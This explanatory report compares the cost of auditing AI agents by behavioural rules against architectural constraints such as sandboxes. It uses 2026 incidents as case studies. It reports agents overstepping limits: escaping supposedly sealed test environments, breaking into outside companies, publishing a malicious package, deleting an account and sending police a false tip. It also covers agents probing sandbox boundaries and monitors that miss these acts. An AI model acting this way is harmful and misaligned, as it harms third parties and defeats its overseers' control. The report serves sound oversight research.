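# What it costs to check that AI agents obey: behavioural rules compared with architectural constraints

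## Two kinds of requirement and what it costs to check them

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task. It searches files, sends messages, queries databases or runs code, then reads the results and chooses its next step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the program that supplies the model's inputs, carries out its actions, stores its state and checks for errors. A company that wants to control an agent can instruct the model how to behave, or it can build the harness and the underlying machine so that the agent cannot take certain actions.

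A behavioural rule is a requirement, written in ordinary language and open to interpretation, on what an agent should do or avoid. An architectural constraint is a limit on what the agent can reach or do, enforced by software or hardware outside the model. For an agent that answers customers' emails for an online shop, "Do not share customer data improperly" is a behavioural rule. "This process can connect only to these two addresses", meaning the shop's order database and its mail server, is an architectural constraint. Both guard against leaks, and a careful shop would have both.

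The two kinds of requirement differ in what it takes to show that the agent complied. The audit cost is what the auditor, who may be an employee, an outside firm or a regulator, pays for computing, staff time, false alarms and repeated checks. This cost hardly matters for an agent that handles one email a week, but it may determine which requirements anyone checks at all for an agent that handles thousands a day.

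### What an auditor has to examine

The evidence for checking the data-sharing rule is the transcript of each run, where a run is the agent's work on one task from start to finish. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The shop's auditor wants to know both what the agent wrote and what the mail server sent.

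The auditor also has to interpret the word "improperly", which means deciding whether a detail counts as customer data, who received it, and whether that person needed it for the task. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests agents for contextual integrity, the idea that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. In a sample of 50 tasks, annotators checked privacy rules that a language model had drafted. One annotator had to decide two questions that the transcript does not answer. The annotator thought that hotel staff could properly learn some of a guest's preferences, because the staff could then give better service, but objected to telling a bank manager what a withdrawal was for.

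People can agree closely when the question is narrow enough. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, three annotators judged whether each of 600 pieces of information was appropriate to use for the task, and they agreed 95.8% of the time. The benchmark's own labels matched the human majority in 86.5% of cases, and in 80 of the 81 mismatches the humans allowed what the label forbade. If an auditor applied such labels to live runs and the labels erred in the same way, nearly all the errors would be false alarms that someone would have to clear.

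AI judges are the obvious way to spend less on human readers, but they can miss violations. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace agents, an AI judge decided whether an agent's output had used sensitive information. It matched the human consensus 88% of the time, but in 38 of its 43 errors it missed a use that people had seen. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that leading models disagreed substantially with one another about privacy leaks until researchers showed them human annotations of reference answers, which have to be paid for before the first audit.

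According to Anthropic, code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle and poor at nuance. Model graders are more flexible, but they cost more and need to be calibrated against human graders. Human graders are the most reliable, but they are slow and expensive. If a rule contains a word like "improperly", models or people have to do most of the checking.

A verdict on one run is also weak evidence about the next. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which concerns the EU's data protection law, notes that the same deployment can comply in one dialogue and not in another, with no change in code, prompt or model weights. An agent also usually has to follow many instructions and constraints at once. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, from developers, deployers, regulators and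 users. Each needs a verdict of yes, no or not applicable.

To audit the network limit, the auditor reads the network policy that the operating system or firewall applies to the process and confirms that it allows only two addresses. The auditor also tries to reach a third address from inside the process and looks for ways around the policy, such as a second process that relays traffic. None of this requires predicting what the agent will say to customers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise states that testers can check limits on a system's operating envelope, the boundary of what it may do, without enumerating its behaviour.

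Financial auditors have worked this way for years. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, describes a procedure for fully automated controls called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years the auditor may skip that test after verifying that the control has not changed. This is allowed only while the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective and auditors keep testing them. The auditor must eventually set a new baseline.

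Two of the standard's warnings also apply to agents. The first is that an automated control can depend on data outside it, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. If the shop's policy identifies its mail server by domain name, anyone who can point that name at another server can change the limit without editing the policy. The second is that auditors must test a control directly and may not infer that it works from an absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a thousand clean transcripts are weak evidence that the firewall works, since the agent may never have tried a third address.

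Passing the network audit does not show that the agent follows the data-sharing rule, though. The agent can still email one customer's home address to another through a server it is allowed to use. Because the network limit prevents only some leaks, comparing the costs of the two checks is fair only where they provide similar protection.

### A cost model

The costs over some period, say a year, can take this form:

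Behavioural audit = S + N·q·(r + f·h)

Architectural audit = S′ + M·k + L

- S is the cost of writing the behavioural rule, including any examples and annotations that reviewers need.
- N is the number of runs.
- q is the share of runs that the auditor reviews, also called coverage.
- r is the price of one review, whether a person or a monitor (a program that reads runs and flags suspected violations) carries it out.
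- f is the share of reviewed runs that the review flags.
- h is the human cost of looking into one flag.
- S′ is the cost of designing and building the limit.
- M is the number of configuration changes, counting each periodic recheck as a change.
- k is the price of checking one change.
- L is the value of the legitimate work that the limit prevents.

The cost of the behavioural audit grows with the number of runs, and the cost of the architectural audit grows with the number of changes. Unlike the other terms in the sum, L is not paid to an auditor, but leaving it out would make the most restrictive limit look like the best choice.

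*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives some idea of the sizes of r and f. The researchers ran an AI auditor over a public set of safe and unsafe agent runs. It detected 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones, using about 47,800 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per run. The researchers then tuned a set of simple rules to decide when to call the auditor. This reduced token use to 14,600 per run and false alarms to 5.9%, but detection fell to 72.8%. An auditor can therefore lower r by accepting a higher miss rate, the share of violations that go unflagged, but the formula doesn't include the harm those violations do.

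Reviews can be far cheaper than that when the rules are specific. *PolicyGuard* (2026) added an AI verifier to a simulated airline agent to check the agent's actions against the airline's policy. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the cost of 200 runs rose from $10.83 to $13.08, an increase of about one cent per run. The verifier also added 13 seconds to the average task, and customers might mind that delay more than the extra cost.

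For architectural constraints, the effort goes into S′. *Tether* (2026), which enforces formal policies on agents, describes writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules, seven of them just to protect secrets, plus numerous lists of exemptions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) puts rule-based blocking at milliseconds per rule, which is so little time that the architectural formula has no per-run term.

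Suppose, for illustration, that building the limit costs $20,000 more than writing the rule, that the configuration never changes and that the limit blocks no useful work. Suppose also that the auditor reviews every run at $0.60 and no review raises a flag. The behavioural audit then becomes the more expensive option after about 33,300 runs ($20,000 / $0.60).

Both the $20,000 and the $0.60 are assumptions, there to show the arithmetic. A real shop would have to put in its own prices.

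In general the break-even number of runs is

N* = (S′ + M·k + L − S) / (q·(r + f·h))

and it moves a long way with the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption of the example.

| Change to the example | Behavioural cost per run | Extra cost of the limit | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $20,000 | 33,300 runs |
| Reviews flag 11.8% of runs, at $5 of staff time each | $1.19 | $20,000 | 16,800 runs |
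| The auditor reviews one run in ten | $0.06 | $20,000 | 333,000 runs |
| A review costs 1.1 cents | $0.011 | $20,000 | 1.8 million runs |
| 50 configuration changes, at $200 per check | $0.60 | $30,000 | 50,000 runs |

The price of review alone can change the answer by a factor of more than fifty. Reviewing only one run in ten also saves money, but the auditor then knows much less. Sampling theory can be used to estimate how much less.

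Some cases have no break-even point. L may grow with the number of runs. If one run in a hundred needs a website that the limit blocks, and each failure loses $60 of work, then L is $0.60 per run, the same as the cost of the behavioural audit, and the shop never recovers the $20,000. M can also grow with the number of runs. An agent that gets a new list of permitted addresses for every task has as many configurations as runs, and someone or something has to check each list.

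The claim that architectural constraints cost less to check at scale is therefore a hypothesis, which the following cases test. It should hold where one stable limit covers many runs and blocks little useful work, but fail where configurations change as often as tasks do, where reviews become nearly free, or where the limit doesn't prevent the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

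Legislators face a similar choice, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out its economics in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He calls a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. He calls it a standard if a court settles its content after people have acted, for example by deciding what "reasonable speed" meant on a particular road in particular weather. In Kaplow's terms, the shop's behavioural rule about customer data is a standard.

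Rules typically cost more to create than standards, because somebody has to work out beforehand what they should forbid. Standards cost more to use, because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act, and an adjudicator has to interpret them again when judging past conduct. Drafting happens once but interpretation happens every time the question arises, so which is cheaper depends on how often it arises. A precise rule is worth the cost of drafting for conduct that recurs constantly in much the same form. For rare or very varied conduct, the drafters would be working out answers to questions that hardly anyone will ask.

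This is the break-even calculation with S′ as the drafting cost and r as the cost of interpretation. The parallel is imperfect because an architectural constraint is always a rule in Kaplow's sense, with its content set in advance, while a behavioural rule can be either a rule or a standard. For example, "Never refund more than $100" is a behavioural rule if it appears only in the agent's instructions, but a script can check it. Some of the savings that people credit to architecture may therefore come from stating requirements precisely.

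Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to them. The network limit does not depend on the agent's understanding, because an agent that misunderstands the limit still cannot connect.

Precise commands forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, a familiar defect that Kaplow treats as over- and underinclusiveness. The cost model counts the harmless work that the limit blocks, as L, but omits the harm that the limit permits, such as the customer's address being sent out through the permitted mail server.

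### What a mechanism can enforce by watching one run

Some requirements cannot be enforced by monitoring a program as it runs, however much anyone spends on it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch the steps of a single execution and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way, as does a harness that approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls.

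Schneider derives three conditions on any policy that such a mechanism can enforce:

1. The policy must judge each execution by itself. Formally, a set of executions Π satisfies the policy exactly when some test p holds for every execution σ in Π.
2. If a partial execution fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too. The mechanism cannot see the future, so it cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
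3. Any execution that fails must already fail after a finite number of steps, or the mechanism would never get to act.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. They state that some bad thing never happens, and each violation has a definite point after which nothing can repair it. These mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, they cannot enforce "Nobody waits more than 30 seconds for this file", because time keeps passing after the mechanism stops the program.

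Schneider gives an example of a policy that fits: a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The mechanism needs two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it refuses every send in the second. Spending limits work in much the same way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents with tools and shows that a daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs only a running total per recipient per day.

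A requirement that something eventually happens does not meet Schneider's conditions, which apply to whoever has to decide while the run is still going. Under Ray's "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", an agent that has not yet confirmed might still do so at the next step, so no partial run proves a violation. Nor can the harness refuse the payment as a precaution, since that would also stop runs in which the confirmation would have followed. It can enforce a weaker rule that permits no action after a payment except the confirmation. The agent may then stall forever, but it cannot do anything else before confirming. An auditor who reads transcripts afterwards has an easier task, because they can check whether the finished run contains the confirmation.

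Monitoring single runs fails for information flow for another reason: a leak may be visible only when runs are compared. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user has the same free slots in two runs, but the Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting in the first and a confidential job interview in the second. The assistant offers Tuesday at ten in the first run and Thursday at two in the second. Both slots are free, so neither message is wrong on its own, but the choice of slot depends on a reason that the assistant had no permission to reveal. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these leaks, however capable the model inside it.

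An architectural constraint can avoid this problem. If the assistant receives a calendar feed that contains only "free" and "busy", its offers cannot depend on reasons it never saw. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow similarly enforce a stricter policy that implies the one people wanted. With this feed, however, the assistant can no longer identify which appointments could move, and that loss to the user belongs in L.

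Having the right logical form does not make a requirement easy to check, either. "Never email personal data to anyone off the approved list" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at one identifiable step. But Ray points out that only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal data. The harness can look up the recipient in a list, but it needs a monitor to check the contents. The monitor can miss violations and raise false alarms, so r, f and h apply again at the point of enforcement.

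Even the two-state policy on files and messages is harder to apply than it looks. It holds only if the designer has found every way the program can send a message, and some of these, in Schneider's words, may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run arbitrary commands might send a message through its email tool, by putting the text into the address of a web page it requests, or by saving it to a folder that another machine copies. If the designer misses one of these, the limit passes its own tests even though the agent can still send messages.

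## Sealed test environments that were not sealed: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. They usually do this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits an agent's access to files, networks and credentials. Having no internet connection is one of the simplest architectural constraints, and most of these tests lose little from it. It should also be one of the easiest to check, because the sandbox is either connected or it isn't, and this should seldom change.

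In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records, reported three cases on 30 July and later added a fourth. Anthropic's agents used a connection that people had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A simple test would have found the open connection but not the flaw.

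### What the agents did in Anthropic's tests

The tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a network to retrieve hidden information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have access, and neither company knew.

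Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name, broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs attacked that company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

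Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found the break-ins, which might otherwise have stayed unknown for much longer.

### Searching the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified the three cases the next day. The review had covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have obtained internet access, but it was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company, in its hurry to disclose, had relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access.

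Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it entered a third party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

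Someone has to identify which runs to review before the review can start. Anthropic chose the runs where it believed internet access was possible, but a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents. The cost model treats the number of runs, N, as known and has no term for the work of identifying them.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests, training runs and the logs of agents that worked for other agents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

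At the $0.60 a review assumed in the cost model, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost $5.5 million, and reading all 481 million would cost $289 million. The true costs could be much lower, because Anthropic runs its own models, or much higher, because some of its transcripts are enormous. The filter cut the number of reviews by a factor of about fifty. Its miss rate is harder to judge, because it picked up all four known incidents but its designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

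The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows of it, and calls Anthropic's post "a detailed account of how expensive knowing is". It adds that hardly any other developer could have run a search on this scale.

After finding the runs, people still had to decide what the models had done wrong. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as people intend. The models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this assessment. It now thought that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

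The change of mind took a good deal of research. In one experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result the original had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said the system was real after about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed runs with altered evidence, questioned the models at many points and examined their internal activity. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant. METR's separate investigation was to last at least eight weeks.

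The cost model's example put h, the cost of looking into one flag, at $5, but looking into a serious incident may take specialists weeks. By contrast, the finding that the environment had an open internet connection needed no interpretation, and nobody has had to revise it.

### Testing the connection beforehand

A connection test can be a short script that runs on the machines in the test environment, tries to reach a few outside addresses, and reports a failure if it reaches any of them. If each test cost a cent, testing before each of the 141,006 runs would have cost about $1,400. Reviewing the same runs at $0.60 each would cost about $84,600, and the reviewer would learn of a break-in only after it had happened.

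The script has to run in the right places, though. Opus 4.7's environment had direct internet access, so even a crude test would have found the problem. Mythos 5 got out using credentials that it found during the exercise, so a script that ran only on the machine where the agent started might well have reported that environment as sealed. Anthropic therefore writes of validating "all internet access paths", which includes paths from machines that the agent is supposed to break into. Schneider described the same difficulty of finding every way a program can send a message, but it is manageable here because the designers know which machines they put in the environment and each test has a clear answer.

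Anthropic's statements about prevention became firmer. In July it said that validating these paths beforehand and monitoring in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In September it wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. The missing layers included a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, so nobody ran that test. The company had monitored some high-risk tests, in some cases as they ran, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. With six offending runs among 141,006, a small sample would most likely have contained none of them.

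Splitting the work between two companies probably made things worse, since each could assume the other had closed the connection. Someone has to be responsible for running even a check that costs a cent. These tests show why the American auditing standard discussed earlier forbids auditors to infer from an absence of errors that a control works. Well over 100,000 runs had passed without a break-in, even though the connection had been open in some of the environments all along.

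Under Anthropic's new practices, tests of hacking ability run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that supplies the model. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. An evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs, and architectural constraints should take little work to audit when one check covers that many. Anthropic applies the practices to its own tests and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them.

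Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, although none of these had led to a break-in to outside systems. Sandboxes evidently drift from their intended settings often enough that a test from last spring is little evidence of how they are configured today, so the check will need repeating.

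The incidents also interrupted useful work. Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly paused its internal tests, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. A fair assessment would compare these interruptions with the effort of running the connection test that could have prevented them.

### What a clearer instruction would have done

The prompts in these tests stated that the model had no internet access, but they contained no behavioural rule about using the internet and no list of the systems in scope. That statement turned out to be false and may have done harm, because a model that has read that it cannot reach the internet has some reason to assume that whatever it reaches is simulated. The new practices call for instructions instead, such as "You should not access the internet", and a list of permitted targets and actions.

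Replays of the incidents give some idea of how well such instructions work. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

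Opus 4.7 was much less likely to act against the real company when it saw signs that it lacked permission. In the unmodified replays, it went on to do so about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, most of it harmless reading, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

So a clear rule would probably have helped, and it takes almost no effort to write. But the effect on Mythos 5 faded within three turns, and its real run contained nearly 1,900 actions. The tests were replays from chosen moments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, an auditor who saw the rule in the prompt could not conclude that the model would still be following it ten hours later. A closed connection works the same way throughout a run.

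### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

The alternative to a sealed environment is a monitor that reads what the agent does and raises an alarm or intervenes. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents from its July report.

One group is the classifiers that ship with the company's public models to stop people using the models for cyberattacks. These would have blocked all three, because they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript and a single flag is enough to end a session. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens, most likely because the instructions described an offensive exercise. The company therefore does not use them in tests of hacking ability, where they would end nearly every legitimate run.

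The other two monitors make finer distinctions. Auto mode, a feature of the company's coding agent Claude Code, checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that seem dangerous. The agent can then try something else. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage, but also for unusually reckless behaviour.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Would auto mode have stopped it? | Would the offline monitor have flagged it? |
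|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably | Probably not: it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Probably | Yes: it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Not reliably | Yes, because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because the run looked much like an ordinary exercise and the monitor had instructions not to block those. Like the agent, the monitor had to judge whether a given target was part of the exercise, and it had little more information than the agent did.

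The offline monitor failed on the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor read this reasoning, accepted it, and treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%.

The research model's case suggests that monitors should not ignore what an agent writes about its own motives. The monitor flagged none of that model's actions or their results, and probably caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and described it. To catch both kinds of incident, an auditor would have to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate the flags from both passes. That roughly doubles r, the price of a review, and raises f, the share of runs flagged.

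After the incidents, Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, and reports that it catches these behaviours reliably. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company designed the monitor with these incidents in mind. Catching a handful of known break-ins also does not show how many harmless runs the monitor would interrupt. Across 481 million transcripts, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 481,000 interruptions.

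### When the agent is supposed to have internet access

Some tests need the live internet, so a connection test is no use for them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of these was a police page with a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

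Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers all four much less severe than the break-ins and says their effects were minimal. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

In this case, the model had behavioural rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything "destructive". They did not prohibit submitting forms. The word "destructive" is open to interpretation, like "improperly" in the online shop's rule about customer data. Most people would say it covers a false witness statement, but it more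 readily suggests deleting files.

Nobody noticed the false tip for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October, when the company told them, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip 19 days after publishing the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. It had said the scan found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins, which does not rule out less severe cases like this one.

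Anthropic responded with an architectural constraint. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (company report, quoted in Bot Mutiny). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the cut-off. Anthropic could not yet verify that its agents were following the behavioural rules, so it imposed a limit that it could verify.

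While the connection is off, the company loses work (L in the cost model) because it cannot observe how its models behave on real websites, where customers will use them. A narrower limit might preserve more of that work. For example, a filter that blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip and still let the model read pages, but the model could not practise tasks such as booking a table.

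The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had the same problem when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. On 4 August it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. When a test requires internet access, Anthropic now works with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model leaves its declared scope. This again relies on a monitor, which can miss violations and raise false alarms.

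### A flaw that nobody knew about

OpenAI's case is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to rely on architectural constraints. *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated sandbox where the company was evaluating their hacking abilities. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR investigated the incident in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

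This sandbox would have passed a configuration check, which compares the settings with the intended ones and tries the routes its designers have thought of. The settings were as intended, and nobody had thought of this route. The sandbox would also have passed attestation, which provides signed evidence of the software and settings a machine is running, because the flawed software was what OpenAI meant to run.

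Finding an unknown flaw requires looking for it as an attacker would. Anthropic now has its unreleased models try to escape from its own sandboxes so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find. It asks outside testers to do the same before an evaluation, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It recommends that they test at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and each run gives the model another chance to find a way out.

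This work has no natural end. If a model tries for a week and fails, the tester has learned that this model did not find a way out in a week, but a more capable model may find one in an afternoon. Testers cannot use the financial auditors' shortcut of not retesting an unchanged control, because a sandbox can stay the same while the agent inside it becomes better at escaping. In the cost model, M would have to include every new model as a change, even if the configuration stayed the same, and k, the price of checking one change, would be the price of a serious attempt to break out.

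Architecture may still be cheaper to check than behaviour. Suppose a serious attempt costs $50,000 and a company repeats it for five new models a year. The total of $250,000 would pay for reviewing about 417,000 runs at $0.60 each. A company with hundreds of millions of transcripts quickly exceeds that number, but a small firm with a few thousand runs a year does not and would have to rely on its supplier's testing. In either case, the spending does not provide the near-certainty that a connection test gives about an open connection.

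How much an undiscovered flaw matters also depends on whether agents look for it. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks that required probing or breaking a sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The exploits in that simulation were intentionally easy, so the figures measure willingness rather than skill, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently in a real sandbox. Still, the results suggest that the same sandbox is safer with some models than with others, and inspecting the sandbox would not show which models are safer.

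The security company Sophos advises people to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they can prove that it is contained. OpenAI's case suggests that this is hard to prove, which is a reason to also monitor the agent while it runs. The classifier that Anthropic built in August watches for agents that aggressively probe their environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. In either case it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Whether an agent has made an unexpected connection is a yes-or-no fact, so a program outside the sandbox can watch for it without knowing how the agent got out. Recognising that an agent is still looking for a way out requires judgement about its behaviour.

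## OpenAI's continuous monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI uses AI agents for much of its own programming and research. During 2026 it expanded a system that continuously monitors these agents, and it published some figures on the volume, alerts, delay and computing involved. These figures give a rough idea of what it takes to check behaviour when coverage is close to 100%.

### March: one strong model reads nearly everything

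In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviewed 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local setups. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, which received the full transcript of each run.

The system had been running for five months by then. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real run reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

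If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one run in 20,000 raised an alert. Reading 20 million runs at the $0.60 assumed in the cost model would cost $12 million, while the alerts would cost $100,000 in total if each took $100 of a specialist's time. With alerts this rare, nearly all the money would go on reading runs in which the monitor finds nothing.

So few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others. That is mildly reassuring, but employees report only what they notice. Calculating the miss rate would require knowing how many violations those tens of millions of runs contained.

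Some runs are hard to judge even after a person has read them. In one case, an automated process had sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent began replying with instructions to delete a folder of login keys, and added that the user was angry and insisted on it. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to hijack whoever was reading. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. The two explanations would need different fixes, and readers can't tell from the transcript which is right.

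The March monitor reviewed runs after they had ended, and serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. A network limit already blocks a forbidden connection before any data leaves.

Checking during the run can also mean more reading. In a run of 1,000 steps with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads everything once at the end reads 500,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole history so far after every hundredth step, it reads 2.75 million, and if it does so after every step, it reads about 250 million. Engineers can avoid much of this by storing the results of earlier processing, or by showing the monitor only the latest steps, though it may then miss a pattern that builds up over hours.

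OpenAI had a related problem that summer during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### August: what the 20% is a share of

OpenAI widened the monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new requirements. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. It then extended the requirement to all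 inference (running the model to produce output) in which Astra uses tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", and says the figure varies substantially between workloads. The inference compute being monitored is what the monitored models use to produce output. It excludes the compute used to adjust weights during training and all unmonitored inference.

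For example, suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power, uses 600 for inference and monitors 200 of those. Monitoring then takes another 40 units, or 4% of the company's total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports the estimate correctly but then describes it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which would be 200 units in this example. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so nobody outside the company can work out the real total. OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

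In the cost model, a 20% overhead means that r, the price of a review, is one fifth of the price of the run. At that rate, the $0.60 review in the earlier example would be for a run that cost $3 to compute, and a $300 run would need $60 of monitoring.

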